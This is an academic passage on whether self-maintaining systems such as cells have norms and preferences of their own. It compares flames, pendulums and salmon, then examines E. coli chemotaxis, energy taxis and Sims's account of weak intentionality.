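Suppose our cell has a gauge. When its store is down to 50 units and still falling, the cell starts to swim. Swimming uses 2 extra units a minute, so the cell loses 4 units a minute instead of 2. After five minutes it reaches a rich patch, stops swimming, and takes in 8 units a minute. The table compares it with a cell that stays in the poor patch.

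| Minute | Store of the cell that stays | Store of the cell that swims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 (starts to swim) |
| 30 | 40 | 30 (reaches the rich patch) |
| 40 | 20 (breaks up) | 60 |

At minute 30 the swimmer has less energy than the cell that stayed, but its prospects are much better. If it had swum into a barren patch, it would have had two minutes left. It would still have been alive and making its own parts, but its attempt to escape would have failed. Monitoring therefore lets the cell do better or worse while it lives, which all-or-nothing self-production could not explain.

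An observer can calculate the time left even for things that monitor nothing. A candle with 60 grams of wax that burns 6 grams an hour has ten hours left, but it does nothing differently as that time runs out. Because the cell monitors its condition, its behaviour depends on how close it is to the limit and which way it is heading.

Barandiaran and Moreno add that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the rest of the organism. A cell that slowed down as its fuel ran out would be responding to the shortage without regulating anything. Our cell moves faster when it is short of energy, so its gauge must be able to affect its movement independently of the fuel supply. Barandiaran and Moreno still think basic metabolism is enough to explain where purposes and norms come from, and that regulation is added to it. Di Paolo gives regulation a larger role because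 he doubts that self-production alone can make anything matter to a system.

The psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard reached a similar position by distinguishing two levels of self-maintenance. A candle flame maintains itself because its heat vaporises wax and creates a draught that brings in oxygen, but it has only this one way of doing so. A recursively self-maintaining system has at least two ways of maintaining itself and switches between them when conditions change, as the cell in our example does when it stops feeding where it is and swims elsewhere.

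Bickhard used the switch to explain how an organism could be wrong about something. When the cell starts to swim, its response presupposes that something better is nearby. If this is false, the cell can detect the error because its store will keep falling. This account is attractive because misrepresentation is hard to explain. But the cell doesn't need an internal picture of the rich patch, and a critic could say that the "presupposition" is only a theorist's description of when swimming works.

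### Flames and hurricanes

A candle flame meets the first two steps of the argument. It exists only because it keeps burning, and some conditions sustain it while others put it out. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, point out that it is also selective about its surroundings, since oxygen or nitrogen dioxide can keep it alight but argon can't. Yet we don't usually say that a flame seeks or values oxygen. Proponents of the argument therefore need to show why it applies to organisms but not to flames, or accept that flames have standards of their own.

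Each of the stricter accounts can exclude the flame. Maturana and Varela can say that it doesn't build a boundary or make the components it needs, and Bickhard can say that it has no alternative way to maintain itself. Huffermann explains Di Paolo's answer by imagining a candle under a glass. An ordinary flame uses up the oxygen and goes out, but if the candle tried to escape from the glass, onlookers would have good reason to think it was alive.

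Hurricanes are a harder case because they have much more structure. Warm seawater evaporates, rises and condenses, releasing heat that makes the air rise faster. This strengthens the winds, which increase evaporation. A hurricane therefore helps to produce the conditions it needs to continue, and it weakens over land or cold water. But the surrounding winds largely determine its path, and it doesn't change course to avoid land. Its own winds also stir up colder water from below, which tends to weaken it. There is no sign that it detects these threats and compensates for them.

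A physical theory that treats hurricanes and organisms alike tends to miss this difference. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, discuss Rod Swenson's proposal that systems that energy flows through organise themselves in whatever way uses up the available energy fastest. They object that an organism that did this would soon die. Organisms store energy and use it to reach sources that are not yet affecting them, as our cell does when it swims to the rich patch. Swenson acknowledges that living things redirect energy towards distant ends in this way, but Froese and colleagues reply that his theory doesn't explain how living things became able to do so.

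Montévil and Mossio (2015) try to distinguish organisms from other systems by what organisms build. *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* separates processes, which are the changes that occur as matter and energy flow through a system, from constraints, which affect a process but stay the same while doing so. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Whether something counts as a constraint depends on the time scale. An enzyme may be stable for the fraction of a second that a reaction takes, but over hours or days it wears out and the cell has to replace it.

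A system achieves closure of constraints when its constraints depend on one another for their maintenance. For example, a cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and some of those enzymes help to make the material that repairs the membrane. A system with this kind of closure is still open as a whole, exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings.

Closure of constraints explains what it means for a part to have a function. The membrane is supposed to hold the enzymes together because the organisation that maintains the membrane depends on it to do this. A leaking membrane therefore fails by a standard that comes from the cell. A candle has no comparable set of different structures that maintain one another. Its wick and solid wax constrain the flame, but the flame destroys them. Its draught comes closer, because the flame both produces it and depends on it, but the draught is a single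 pattern of flow.

It is still unclear whether a single self-maintaining pattern is enough for a simpler kind of purpose. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) consider closure very unlikely outside biology, but they say the status of self-organising systems such as flames remains controversial. The philosopher Justin Garson objects that closure of constraints applies to many simple systems that nobody would call alive. Defenders of closure can add conditions to exclude these systems, but they need a reason for each condition beyond the fact that it excludes them. Adaptivity is easier to justify, because without some form of it a system does nothing about its own decline.

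### The pendulum and the free energy principle

A hanging pendulum fails the first step of the argument because it doesn't have to do anything to go on existing. Its rod and weight will last just as well if it never moves. If someone pushes it, it swings back and eventually comes to rest where it started, which looks a little like correcting an error. It is a useful test because some theories explain life in terms of stability, and a pendulum is very stable.

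The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby accepted the comparison between organisms and pendulums. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, quotes him as saying that every machine performs an act of selection as it goes to equilibrium. He thought the pendulum was a trivial case and the organism an interesting one because of the scale of events involved. Ashby wanted to eliminate purpose from the explanation of behaviour, so it didn't trouble him that his account gave the organism no more purpose than the pendulum.

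According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, a more recent theory of this type, systems that persist act as if to minimise surprise. "Surprise" is a technical term for how improbable a state is, given the kind of system it is. If p(s) is the probability of finding the system in state s, its surprise in that state is −ln p(s). A state with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. A fish is usually in water, so being on a beach is a high-surprise state for it, and a fish that avoids such states will tend to live longer. Surprise is often too hard to calculate directly. Free energy is easier to calculate and is never lower than surprise, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.

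The free energy principle connects survival with prediction and perhaps with more complex kinds of thought, so it appears to provide what the argument from self-maintenance needs. However, the philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that the principle does not distinguish an organism from a pendulum. A pendulum with some friction is most likely to be hanging straight down. If someone pulls it to one side, it is in an improbable state, and its return reduces its "surprise", the principle's measure of improbability. Nave concludes that defenders of the principle must either treat talk of goals as a convenient way to describe both systems or accept that pendulums have goals too.

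In 2018, Michael Kirchhoff and other defenders of the principle, including Friston, tried to find a third option. They argued that linked pendulums do only the most basic version of what the principle describes, while organisms have internal models that extend into the future, which let them choose between actions by their likely consequences. This ability does distinguish most animals from pendulums.

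Nave's main example is a problem for this reply. Britain's Electricity Control Centre keeps the national grid at 400 kilovolts across about 5,000 miles of power lines. It forecasts demand and acts in advance, for instance by calling on a hydroelectric station in Wales before millions of people make their morning coffee. It also helps to maintain the conditions for its own activity, because it needs electricity to operate and its backup generators can only run for a limited time. But it depends on that activity only to keep running. Its wires and transistors don't fall apart in a power cut, and it can carry on as before when the supply returns. A cell depends on its own activity to stay in existence, because it loses its enzymes and its membrane when it runs out of energy.

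Dormant organisms complicate this contrast. Some bacterial spores can survive for years with almost no metabolism and start growing again when conditions improve, much as a control centre can restart after a power cut. Nave's claim that organisms are inherently unstable must therefore be about active organisms or about the long run. A spore eventually deteriorates, and it cannot repair itself without becoming active again. That probably preserves the first step of the argument, but how precarious an organism is then depends on the time scale.

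Nave also rejects a standard definition of a self-maintaining system as a set of precarious processes that enable one another. The water cycle seems to meet this definition, since evaporation, rain and rivers depend on one another, but people don't attribute intentions to it. Nave prefers closure of constraints, because it describes an organism as building the structures that make its activity possible.

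In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), Nave objects that the free energy principle requires a living system to keep to the same most likely pattern of activity over time, whereas organisms change their patterns as they develop and evolve. A caterpillar that kept to the usual states of caterpillars would never become a butterfly. A defender could define the pattern broadly enough to include the whole life cycle, but Nave's thesis argues that nobody can list in advance all the ways an organism might come to behave. In *What Drives the Brain?*, Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) also emphasise change, and suggest that a living system must become partly disorganised to reorganise itself in new ways.

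If Friston's free energy principle applies equally to organisms and pendulums, it cannot explain why an organism would have standards of its own and a pendulum would not. The principle may still be useful for modelling perception or the brain, and those who see it as a mathematical framework for anything that persists won't mind that it covers pendulums.

### Salmon and the history of selection

Pacific salmon stop eating when they return from the sea to fresh water. They use up their reserves swimming upstream, spawn, and die. Biologists would normally call this a success, and would say that a salmon that gave up and went back to the sea had failed. But if an organism's only standard is its own continued existence, the salmon that went back did much better.

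Larry Wright in 1973 and Ruth Millikan in 1984 proposed the main rival to the self-maintenance argument, which is that biological functions depend on history. On Millikan's account, a trait's function is, roughly, whatever it did for earlier organisms that explains why the trait was reproduced. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and have offspring, so pumping is the heart's function. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can't perform it. Salmon swim upstream because earlier salmon that did so left descendants, so a salmon that spawns and dies has succeeded, even though it didn't keep itself alive.

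Huffermann groups accounts based on natural selection with those that treat purpose as a useful way of talking. This seems unfair to Millikan, for whom functions are real whether or not anyone recognises them. Like the self-maintenance account, hers gives organisms standards without relying on a designer or an observer. The two accounts differ on whether those standards come from an organism's present organisation or from its ancestors.

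Basing standards on evolutionary history has odd consequences. A cell that formed by chance, identical molecule for molecule to one of today's bacteria, would swim towards food and starve without it. But it would have no ancestors, so none of its parts would have a function in Millikan's sense, a conclusion Millikan accepts. Anyone who thinks food is good for this cell in the same way as for the bacterium will want an account based on what the cell is doing now.

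Selection can also favour traits that harm the organism that has them. Some genes, for example, spread by destroying sperm that don't carry them, which can reduce the male's fertility. Such a gene is doing what selection favoured it for, but it's hard to see this as a success for the male. Selection seems to supply standards for traits, but showing that a whole organism prefers one thing to another requires something that is good or bad for the organism itself.

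Supporters of the self-maintenance account have two replies to the salmon problem. In the first, Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Alvaro Moreno argued in 2011 that a self-maintaining organisation can extend over more than one generation. Parents and offspring then belong to one larger system, which spawning helps to maintain. This explains why salmon have working reproductive organs, but the standard no longer belongs to the individual fish, which gains nothing from meeting it.

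The other reply comes from Jonas, who denied that survival was the right standard for life. Weber and Varela quote his remark that the question is "duration of what?" On this view, a salmon maintains a certain way of living, which includes spawning. But salmon's need to maintain themselves doesn't determine which way of living they are supposed to maintain. The most obvious answer is the one their ancestors passed on, which brings in history again. A combined account may work best, in which present organisation explains why food is good for a hungry salmon and selection explains why it leaves the sea to spawn.

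### Is what sustains a system good for it?

A sceptic can accept the facts of the worked example, as with Lyon's principles, but leave out the evaluative language. One cell's store fell to 20 units and the cell broke up, and the equation describes this completely without the word "failed".

Villalobos and Ward explain that Maturana throughout his career regarded every physical system, alive or not, as determined by its own structure. Pressing the button on a tape recorder starts the music, but the machine's construction determines what happens next. In the same way, an organism's structure determines how it responds to sugar. Maturana therefore did not think that being determined by their structure set living things apart, and he thought that even the distinction between an organism and its environment was made by observers.

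Villalobos and Ward use Maturana's position to criticise enactivism, the school of Varela, Thompson and Di Paolo. Enactivists often argue that an organism is directed at its surroundings because its sensing and moving affect each other in a closed loop. Villalobos and Ward reply that a loop, like a circle and unlike an arrow, doesn't point at anything. They add that organisms aren't directed at their surroundings just because they interact with some features and ignore others. The water in a mug absorbs material from tea leaves but not from the tea bag, yet it isn't directed at the leaves. If neither a loop nor selectivity is enough alone, enactivists have to explain why the two together would be.

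The circle is a good objection to arguments based only on sensing and moving, but an organism depends on its surroundings in a way that they don't depend on it, as a plant depends on the sun. Huffermann emphasises that the organism's needs give this relation its direction. One-way dependence doesn't by itself settle whether a system has standards of its own, because a flame depends on oxygen in the same way. The cell with a gauge has a better claim to such standards, since it acts to reverse its own decline. Villalobos and Ward mention Di Paolo's adaptivity but leave it aside, so their criticism doesn't show that adaptivity fails.

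Weber and Varela argued differently for the step from what sustains an organism to what is good for it. They followed Jonas, who wrote that "life can only be known by life". In their view, people know from their own experience what it is to strive to go on living, and because we are alive too, we can recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical.

Villalobos and Ward returned to this argument in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science* (2016) and called it a problematic anthropomorphism. Jonas attributed concern and desire to all organisms on the basis of human experience. He recognised that this conflicted with scientific practice, because scientists don't accept natural purposes without an explanation. Villalobos and Ward conclude that enactivists must either give up the inference from human experience or explain what kind of science would allow it.

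Several commentators replied in the same journal. The most direct reply, *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, argues that enactivists in Varela's tradition do try to give a rigorous scientific justification for their claims about purpose. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* argues that "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that Villalobos and Ward's own alternative, which draws on Maturana, may itself be anthropomorphic. *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* accepts the label and proposes a modern anthropomorphism that could be compatible with today's life sciences. *Can the Lived Experience of Living Beings Be Approached through Inference?* (2016) criticises both sides because neither Jonas nor Maturana offers an inference that would solve the problem.

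The appeal to human experience seems the weakest part of Weber and Varela's case. People who need food usually feel hungry, but bacteria may have no feelings, as even Thompson allows, so our own feelings are a poor guide to what bacteria are doing. The scientific justification has to come from the bacterium's organisation, specifically its adaptivity and closure of constraints.

A more modest defence is that "good for the cell" means only "helps to sustain a system that depends on its own activity and regulates itself accordingly". We say that water is good for a plant without implying that the plant enjoys it or that anyone has a duty to water it. In this sense, a cell that swims into a barren patch has failed by a standard that comes from the cell itself. Maturana could agree with all the facts and still prefer to avoid evaluative words, but he would then need another way to distinguish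 a cell that corrects its decline from a flame that goes out.

Froese and colleagues think that this sort of defence makes ends superfluous. If a theorist identifies an organism's ends with the constraints that organise its behaviour, the constraints already explain the behaviour. They propose as a test that behaviour directed at an end must differ from other behaviour in a way that scientists could in principle measure and that ordinary physiology doesn't already explain. They suggest that meaning affects behaviour by making bodily processes less predictable, although they describe this as speculative.

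Few biological explanations would pass such a strict test. Physiologists can in principle explain every event in a failing heart without using the word "failing", and doctors still have good reason to distinguish failing hearts from healthy ones. A standard can be real without being an additional cause. But Froese and colleagues are right that, on the modest defence, the cell's standard has no causal role beyond that of the mechanisms that detect a falling store and start the cell swimming.

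## Preference in a cell: what bacteria seek and avoid

*E. coli*, the best-studied bacterium, steers largely by the chemicals outside it, and it swims towards some it can't use. The imaginary cell in the previous section, by contrast, started to swim because its energy store was running low. If real bacteria worked like that, it would be fairly natural to say that they prefer places with food because they need it. To judge whether *E. coli* prefers anything, we need to know how it steers, and what a preference requires beyond a tendency to end up in one place rather than another.

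### What valence is

According to the philosopher Giovanna Colombetti, the psychologists Kurt Lewin and Edward Tolman used "valence" in the 1930s to mean an object's power to attract or repel. Emotion researchers have since applied the word to the state of the person or animal instead. Lyon and Kuchling (2021), in *Valuing what happens*, call valence half of "core affect", the foundation of emotion, and complain that nobody can currently say what it is or where in nature it occurs. They offer a framework for studying it in any organism, because an organism that can't tell advantage from harm soon dies.

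Under Lyon's 2015 definition of valence, given earlier, value belongs to the whole situation, so sugar can be attractive alone and unattractive when it comes with a poison. The value also depends on the organism's present state, so the same sugar can matter more to a starving cell than to a well-fed one. Bacteria lack the specialised brain systems that mammals use to work out what a signal means "for me". Lyon writes that in bacteria the value is implicit in the processes that control their movement or turn them into spores.

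Valence differs from several things that are easy to confuse with it:

- A fixed response stays the same whatever state the organism is in. A knee jerks when a doctor taps it, whether or not the patient is hungry.
- A choice selects one option from several. A situation can be good or bad for an organism that has only one option, and a choice can occur without any valuing. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* points out that many choices are automatic and may be reflexes.
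- A desire can be for something absent, and can persist while its owner does nothing about it. Valence is a simpler ingredient.
- A feeling is an experience. Lyon's definition doesn't mention experience.

Not everyone accepts the last distinction. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* treats positive and negative states as influences on motivation and learning, without assuming that the animal feels them. But *Consciousness at sea* describes the philosopher Walter Veit's view that negative valence goes together with pain and positive valence with pleasure. On Veit's usage, showing that a bacterium has valence would require showing that it can suffer, which is much harder to investigate than valence in Lyon's sense.

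There is also a dispute about what valence does in animals that have it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that it represents how good or bad something is, while his opponents think it is more like a command, roughly "more of this!" or "less of this!". The dispute hardly arises for a bacterium, because the same chemical change both registers an improvement and keeps the cell swimming. Lyon calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu representations", Millikan's term for signals that convey both how things are and what to do about it.

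### How *E. coli* steers

*E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims with five to ten flagella, long filaments that rotate like propellers. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a "run". When one or more turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell "tumbles", which leaves it pointing in a roughly random direction. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked individual cells under a microscope in 1972 and found that runs typically last about a second and tumbles about a tenth of a second.

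The cell approaches food by delaying its next tumble while conditions are improving, because it can't turn towards the food directly. Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second. Its runs last 1.5 seconds when they take it towards sugar and 1 second when they take it away, and each tumble takes 0.1 seconds. One run in each direction moves it 30 micrometres closer and 20 micrometres back, so it gains 10 micrometres in 2.7 seconds, or about 3.7 micrometres a second on average.

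Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, describe the parts that control this behaviour. The cell has five types of receptor, which stick out through its inner membrane. Tsr detects the amino acid serine, Tar detects aspartate, Trg detects the sugars ribose and galactose, Tap detects short chains of amino acids, and Aer responds to oxygen. Tsr and Tar also detect repellents. Lyon puts the total at more than 10,000 receptors per cell. They affect the motors through a short series of reactions:

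1. An attractant binds to a receptor, which makes an attached enzyme, CheA, less active.
2. CheA's job is to put phosphate on a small protein called CheY, so CheY now gains phosphate more slowly.
3. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing phosphate from CheY, so the amount of CheY with phosphate on it quickly falls.
4. CheY with phosphate makes a motor turn clockwise when it binds to it. Each motor has about 40 places where it can bind. With less of it around, the motors keep turning counterclockwise and the run continues.

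A repellent has the opposite effect. It makes CheA more active and brings the next tumble forward.

With these reactions alone, the cell could detect how much sugar is present, but not whether the amount is rising. For that it needs a memory, which consists of small chemical tags, called methyl groups, on the receptors. The enzyme CheR adds tags at a fairly steady rate, and CheB removes them. CheA activates CheB, so when an attractant makes CheA less active, CheB removes fewer tags and they build up. The extra tags make CheA more active again, until the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling even though the attractant is still there. The number of tags therefore reflects how much attractant there was a little earlier.

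A simplified equation shows how this works as a comparison. Let c be the strength of the present stimulus and m the strength recorded by the tags, and suppose that the cell lengthens its runs in proportion to c − m. The record catches up with the present at the rate

dm/dt = (c − m) / τ,

where τ is the time it takes to catch up, roughly speaking. If the stimulus is constant, m becomes equal to c and the cell behaves as it would with no stimulus at all. If the stimulus rises steadily by r units a second, the record lags behind by rτ units. With a τ of 4 seconds and a rise of half a unit a second, the difference is 2 units for as long as the rise continues. If the stimulus starts to fall, the difference becomes negative and the cell tumbles sooner.

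In 1986 Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg measured how cells respond to brief pulses of chemicals, and concluded that the cells compare roughly the last second with the three seconds before. After a large, sudden change, the tags take much longer to catch up. In *Bayesian-based decipherment of in-depth information in bacterial chemical sensing*, Tanaka, Kazuta and colleagues (2022) fixed each *E. coli* cell to glass by a single flagellum, so that its motor turned the whole cell, then added one of two amino acids. Most cells turned only counterclockwise at first, and took around 400 seconds to start switching directions again.

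This memory lets *E. coli* respond to concentrations across a 100,000-fold range, but it also limits what the cell could be said to prefer. Once adapted, a cell in a uniformly rich solution tumbles about as often as one in a uniformly poor solution. The receptors that adapt in this way respond to whether conditions are getting better or worse, rather than to how good a place is.

### Conflicting signals and changing values

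In *"Decision"-Making in Bacteria* (1974), Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso tested how *E. coli* respond to conflicting signals by exposing them to an attractant and a repellent together. The bacteria moved towards or away from the mixture depending on which chemical was present in the more effective concentration. For example, a little repellent didn't stop them from approaching a strong attractant.

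This is good evidence that the cell responds to a combination of signals, as Lyon's definition of valence requires. It can do this because attractants and repellents push the activity of CheA in opposite directions. But a pair of scales also responds to the balance between two weights, and we don't say that it prefers the heavier one. Lyon adds that the cell's response to mixtures isn't linear, so researchers can't predict it by adding up the responses to each chemical. This makes the cell more complicated than the scales, but a complicated response isn't necessarily a preference.

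Stronger evidence would be a stimulus whose value changes with the cell's own state. Takafumi Mizuno and Yasuo Imae reported such a case in *Conditional inversion of the thermoresponse in Escherichia coli* (1984), a study of mutants that lacked a working serine receptor. Warming made these cells run and cooling made them tumble, as in normal *E. coli*. But after the mutants had adapted to aspartate, warming made them tumble and cooling made them run.

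The cells were attracted to warmth before they adapted to aspartate and repelled by it afterwards. But nobody has shown that they needed warmth less after adapting. The reversal came from a change in the receptor, and a sensor's response can depend on its recent history regardless of what is good for the cell.

*Control of the receptor for galactose taxis in Salmonella typhimurium* describes a case where a cell's sensitivity to a sugar doesn't reflect its needs. *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, responds more strongly to galactose when it has more galactose receptors. Growing normal cells with galactose doesn't make them produce more of these receptors, but growing them with fucose, a similar sugar that they can't break down, does. Galactose did increase the number of receptors in mutants that lacked the enzyme for the first step in using it, so these mutants became more sensitive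 to a sugar they couldn't use in the normal way. The receptors seem to increase when free galactose, or something like it, accumulates inside the cell, and normal cells use up galactose too quickly for that to happen.

### Adler's objection: attraction without benefit

Adler had already found in 1969 that attraction and benefit can come apart in *E. coli*. Researchers had thought that bacteria might find food by detecting its effects on their metabolism. In *Chemoreceptors in bacteria*, Adler gave several reasons to reject this:

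- Some chemicals that the cells use extensively, such as glycerol, did not attract them.
- Some chemicals that they couldn't use did attract them.
- Chemicals went on attracting them when they already had another food available.
- Chemicals with similar structures competed with each other as attractants, but not with chemicals of very different structure. We would expect this if similar molecules bind to the same receptor.
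- Some mutants could no longer find certain chemicals but could still use them as food.

Adler concluded that using a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for being attracted to it. This is a serious objection to the claim that bacteria prefer food because they need it. A cell that swims towards a useless chemical is following a signal, and would do so even if the signal had never been connected with its needs. The finding about cells that already had food is almost as serious a problem, because a preference based on need should weaken once the need is met.

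One reply is that people also follow signals. People who like saccharin have a real preference for sweet things, even though saccharin provides no energy. They presumably like sweetness because it used to be a fairly reliable sign of energy. Similarly, *E. coli* probably has receptors for amino acids and sugars because approaching those chemicals usually helped its ancestors. Following a signal can also be the better strategy. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, points out that a cell can detect traces of a chemical too small to affect its metabolism but still indicating where there is more food.

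This reply shows that a preference can be for something useless. It doesn't show that the bacterium has preferences, because we have other reasons to attribute them to people. Someone who finds out that a sweet drink makes them ill can come to dislike it and, without tasting it again, decide not to buy it. The reply also relies on evolutionary history to connect the signal with the need, as Millikan's account of function does, so anyone who wants the cell's preferences to come from its present organisation needs a different reply.

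### Steering by energy

Such a reply became available when researchers found that some bacteria do steer by their metabolism. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews the evidence. The clearest case is *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium. It ignores chemicals that resemble its foods but that it can't use. If researchers block its ability to use one food, it stops approaching that food but still approaches others. When it has another food available, it stops approaching any of the attractants studied. The better it grows on a chemical, the more strongly the chemical attracts it.

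These results are nearly the reverse of Adler's. Biologists call this behaviour energy taxis, because the cell moves in response to changes in its own energy production. *E. coli* does it too, alongside the behaviour Adler described. It approaches oxygen only if it can use the oxygen, and its movement towards proline and succinate also depends on metabolism. In 1997 Igor Zhulin and colleagues found that *E. coli* approached glycerol at concentrations similar to those where Adler had found no attraction.

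In energy taxis, the signal that guides a cell is more closely tied to benefit, but still imperfectly. The signal might be a change in the flow of electrons through the chain of proteins that releases energy from food. Because this signal comes from using the food, a useless chemical that merely resembles food is less likely to attract the cell. But a poison that increased the flow while damaging the cell in some other way might still attract it.

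Egbert and colleagues asked how much of this behaviour a cell could produce without receptors. Their simulated cells take in two ingredients, a material and a source of energy, and turn them into a catalyst that speeds up the same reaction. The catalyst slowly breaks down, so a cell without these ingredients loses it. The cells run and tumble, and their probability of tumbling rises in proportion to the amount of catalyst. A well-supplied cell therefore tumbles so often that it stays where it is, while a poorly supplied one wanders until it finds somewhere better. In most of the experiments, the researchers placed 100 cells evenly around a square and tracked their movement.

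| What was in the square | What the cells did |
|---|---|
| One patch of food | They gathered in the patch. |
| The same patch, with a different food everywhere | They mostly stayed where they were. |
| Two patches of different foods, and later a chemical that made one food unusable | They left the patch they could no longer use and kept gathering in the other. |
| Food everywhere, and later a patch of poison | They moved away from the poison. |
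| A patch of food that a cell could use only after picking up another chemical elsewhere | It attracted only the cells that had picked up the chemical. |
| Two ingredients that increased in different directions, and some poison | They gathered where the combination kept their metabolism going, and not where either ingredient was most plentiful. |

The results with poison are the most interesting for the question of preference because no cell had a receptor for the poison or any history of selection for avoiding it. The poison repelled the cells because it interfered with their metabolism. Egbert and colleagues conclude that whether a chemical attracts or repels a cell can depend on what the cell can do with it at the time. The same three researchers go further in *Behavioral metabolution* (2012), arguing that a cell of this kind can evaluate a new situation, such as encountering a compound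 that gives it a new way to make its own components.

The researchers present the model as a proof of concept, and it leaves out a lot, including the energy cells use to swim and their depletion of the food around them. The researchers also chose how the catalyst affects tumbling. If they had made it reduce tumbling, well-fed cells would have left the food, and nothing in their metabolism would have corrected this. In real bacteria, the link between metabolism and the motor presumably comes from natural selection, so basing behaviour on metabolism reduces the role of evolutionary history but doesn't remove it.

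Real cells may have a similar link between metabolism and movement. Fumarate, a molecule that cells produce as they use food, acts directly on the motor of *E. coli* and makes tumbling more likely. *E. coli* can also perform a limited kind of chemotaxis after researchers remove most of the usual signalling proteins. As of 2010, nobody had tested whether fumarate was responsible.

Responding only to metabolism has its own problems, as Egbert showed in 2013 with a simpler model. A simulated cell died if it ran out of the products of its metabolism, and burst if it accumulated too much of them. Egbert compared four strategies:

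- A cell that aimed for a fixed level of food outside could kill itself. If it was nearly exhausted and had slightly more food than its target, it moved to where there was less, although a short period of extra food would have saved it.
- A cell that responded only to its internal level of products made the opposite mistake. It kept increasing its food supply until it had recovered, and by then it had so much food that it burst. It survived from fewer starting points than the cell with the fixed target.
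- A cell that responded to changes in its internal level survived from more starting points than either, but sometimes settled in a state where a small disturbance could kill it.
- A cell that responded to internal changes when it was weak, and to the food outside when it was strong, survived from the most starting points and ended up in safer states.

The comparison slightly favours the switching cell, because Egbert tuned six of its settings and only two for each of the others. Death by overfeeding may also be rare in real bacteria. But neither caveat affects the general point. The best amount of food depends on the cell's condition, so a cell that senses only its surroundings or only itself will sometimes do the wrong thing. *E. coli* seems to sense both, though researchers don't know whether it switches between them in this way.

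### Preference or bias?

A boat with a bent rudder tends to go left regardless of what lies on either side, so its tendency is a bias rather than a preference. Three conditions help to distinguish the two, and bacteria meet them to different degrees.

Something that prefers A to B should accept some disadvantage to get A, and should give up A if the disadvantage is too great. Researchers use this to test what animals value, for example by seeing whether an animal will take a risk to get something. *E. coli* passes a simple version of the test in Adler and Tso's experiment, where it enters a weak repellent to reach a strong attractant. The scales pass it too, so making trade-offs is not enough to show preference.

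Preferences are supposed to be transitive. *E. coli* should meet this condition at any one moment, at least on average, because all its receptors affect the same protein, CheA. If signal A lowers CheA's activity more than signal B does, and B lowers it more than C does, then A must lower it more than C does. But this transitivity follows from comparing everything on one scale, which a thermostat also does. The ordering can also change within minutes as the cell adapts.

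Individual cells are erratic, too. Tanaka and colleagues found that genetically identical cells recovered from the same stimulus in very different ways. The average over more than 100 cells was so regular that a statistical program could use it to identify, with 91% accuracy, which of two amino acids the researchers had added, and to distinguish two brands of cola with 80% accuracy. This doesn't show that each bacterium recognises the amino acid, because the program needed the average. Similarly, a clear preference in a population can be a weak and unreliable tendency in each of its members.

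**Sensitivity to need** is the condition that scales and thermostats fail. What an organism seeks should change with its needs, in a way that tends to help it. *A. brasilense* does well because it stops being attracted to a food it can no longer use and ignores other foods when it has enough. Much of what *E. coli* does fails, including its attraction to useless chemicals, but its energy taxis passes. The mutants that reversed their response to temperature are sensitive to their own state, which is different from being sensitive to their needs.

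By these standards, *A. brasilense* has preferences in the intermediate sense described earlier, a disposition to seek one condition over another because of its own needs. So does *E. coli* when it steers by energy. When *E. coli* follows a useless chemical, its behaviour is linked to its needs only through its ancestors, so this counts as a preference only if evolutionary history is enough to make it one. The argument that self-maintenance creates intrinsic norms supports the stricter view that it isn't.

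Even *A. brasilense* lacks much of what a rat or a person with a desire has. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after eating the pellets. In a later test without pellets, these rats pressed the lever less. They seem to have remembered that the lever produced pellets and acted on the pellets' lower value. When researchers prevent *A. brasilense* from using a food, the cell stops approaching it because the food no longer produces the signal that the cell follows. The cell doesn't have to remember the food or anticipate its effects.

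A bacterium could have such preferences without feeling anything, and philosophers disagree about whether it would then have interests that we ought to consider. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor defended biocentrism, the view that every living thing deserves moral consideration. He argued that each organism has a good of its own, which we can promote or damage whether or not the organism is conscious. Peter Singer holds that only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests, so it makes no difference to a bacterium whether it gets what it seeks. Experiments on chemotaxis can't settle this disagreement, because Taylor would grant a good of its own even to a bacterium that never moved, while Singer would deny interests to one that met all three conditions unless it could also feel.

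## Sims's continuum from weak to strong intentionality

*A. brasilense* changes what it seeks according to its needs, but it responds only to what is happening now. Sims (2021), in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, argues that intentionality begins when an organism acts now because of what is likely to happen next. He puts human beliefs and plans at the far end of the same scale. The paper is a reply to the philosopher Fred Adams, who holds that cognition requires concepts.

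Sims draws on Lyon's principle of anticipation for the idea that cognition is directed at the future. He adds intentionality, which Lyon listed in 2006 only as a feature of the human-centred approach. He thinks she overlooked that the biogenic approach shares it. If a yeast cell and a person are both directed at what is coming, researchers who study yeast and those who study human planning are investigating the same capacity in different degrees.

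His proposal also bears on Brentano's puzzle about thoughts whose targets don't exist. An organism can be wrong about what it is preparing for, in which case that thing never exists.

### Weak intentionality

Sims defines an organism as having weak intentionality when its internal dynamics are about a state of its surroundings that it has yet to encounter, and cause behaviour that helps it adapt. These dynamics are patterns of physical and chemical activity, such as changes in which genes are active. He attributes weak intentionality to the whole organism, not to a mental state or mechanism inside it.

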